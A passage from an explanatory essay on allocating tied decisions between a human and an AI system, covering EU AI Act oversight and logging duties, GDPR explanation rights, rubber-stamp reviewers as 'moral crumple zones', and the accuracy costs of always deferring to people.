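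The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or to assess benefit claims. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard or reverse an output. It doesn't require a human to approve every decision. The main exception is that two people must normally confirm a match made by remote biometric identification. Outside that exception, Article 14 seems to permit the lottery as long as someone can step in after it assigns a decision to the AI. These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

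High-risk systems will also have to record events automatically, and organisations using them must keep the logs for at least six months. For a lottery, a useful log would include the evidence that the case was tied, the odds, the result of the draw, both answers if both exist, and any later reversal. It should also show that nobody redrew until they liked the result. Elster describes several lotteries that went wrong without anyone cheating, including the 1970 American draft, where poor mixing spoiled the draw. As a safeguard, an outsider can supply the random numbers after the organisation has fixed the odds and the list of cases.

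Telling someone that a lottery decided their case would be inaccurate and probably inadequate. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that providing a complex formula is not enough. Whoever explains the decision should say that a draw assigned the case to the machine, why the case was in the draw, which facts led the machine to its answer, and how to get a human to review the decision.

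### If the human always decides

A simpler rule is to give every tied case to the human. It avoids most of these legal questions, needs no random numbers and gives the person affected someone to talk to. It is also as accurate as a lottery when the tie is exact.

Assigning a decision to a human avoids Article 22 of the GDPR only if the human really decides. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws heavily on it. A person who approves the machine's answers without weighing them gives the organisation someone to blame but little else. Feier and colleagues cite Elish's term for people in this position, "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for failures they couldn't control.

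Even a human who decides independently does not control which cases arrive. In the Serengeti experiment, the model was far more accurate on the pictures it kept than people were on those it passed on. Comparing those two results would make people look like the weak part of the system, although the model did no better on the pictures it deferred. A fair evaluation would compare people and the model only on the same cases. The rule also sends the human twice as many tied cases as an even lottery would, which may make fatigue worse.

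The rule loses accuracy when the human and the AI seem tied but the AI is in fact more accurate. This would have happened on the low-confidence items that Xu and colleagues studied, where a fair coin would have lost about half as much. In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, people were more accurate than the AI on the statements it was unsure about, and a coin would have given up half of their advantage.

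Recording the machine's answers alongside the human's would reveal this drawback, but only where the correct answer later becomes known. If a bank's staff refuse a loan that the machine would have granted, nobody finds out whether the borrower would have repaid it, so the rule can look better than it is.
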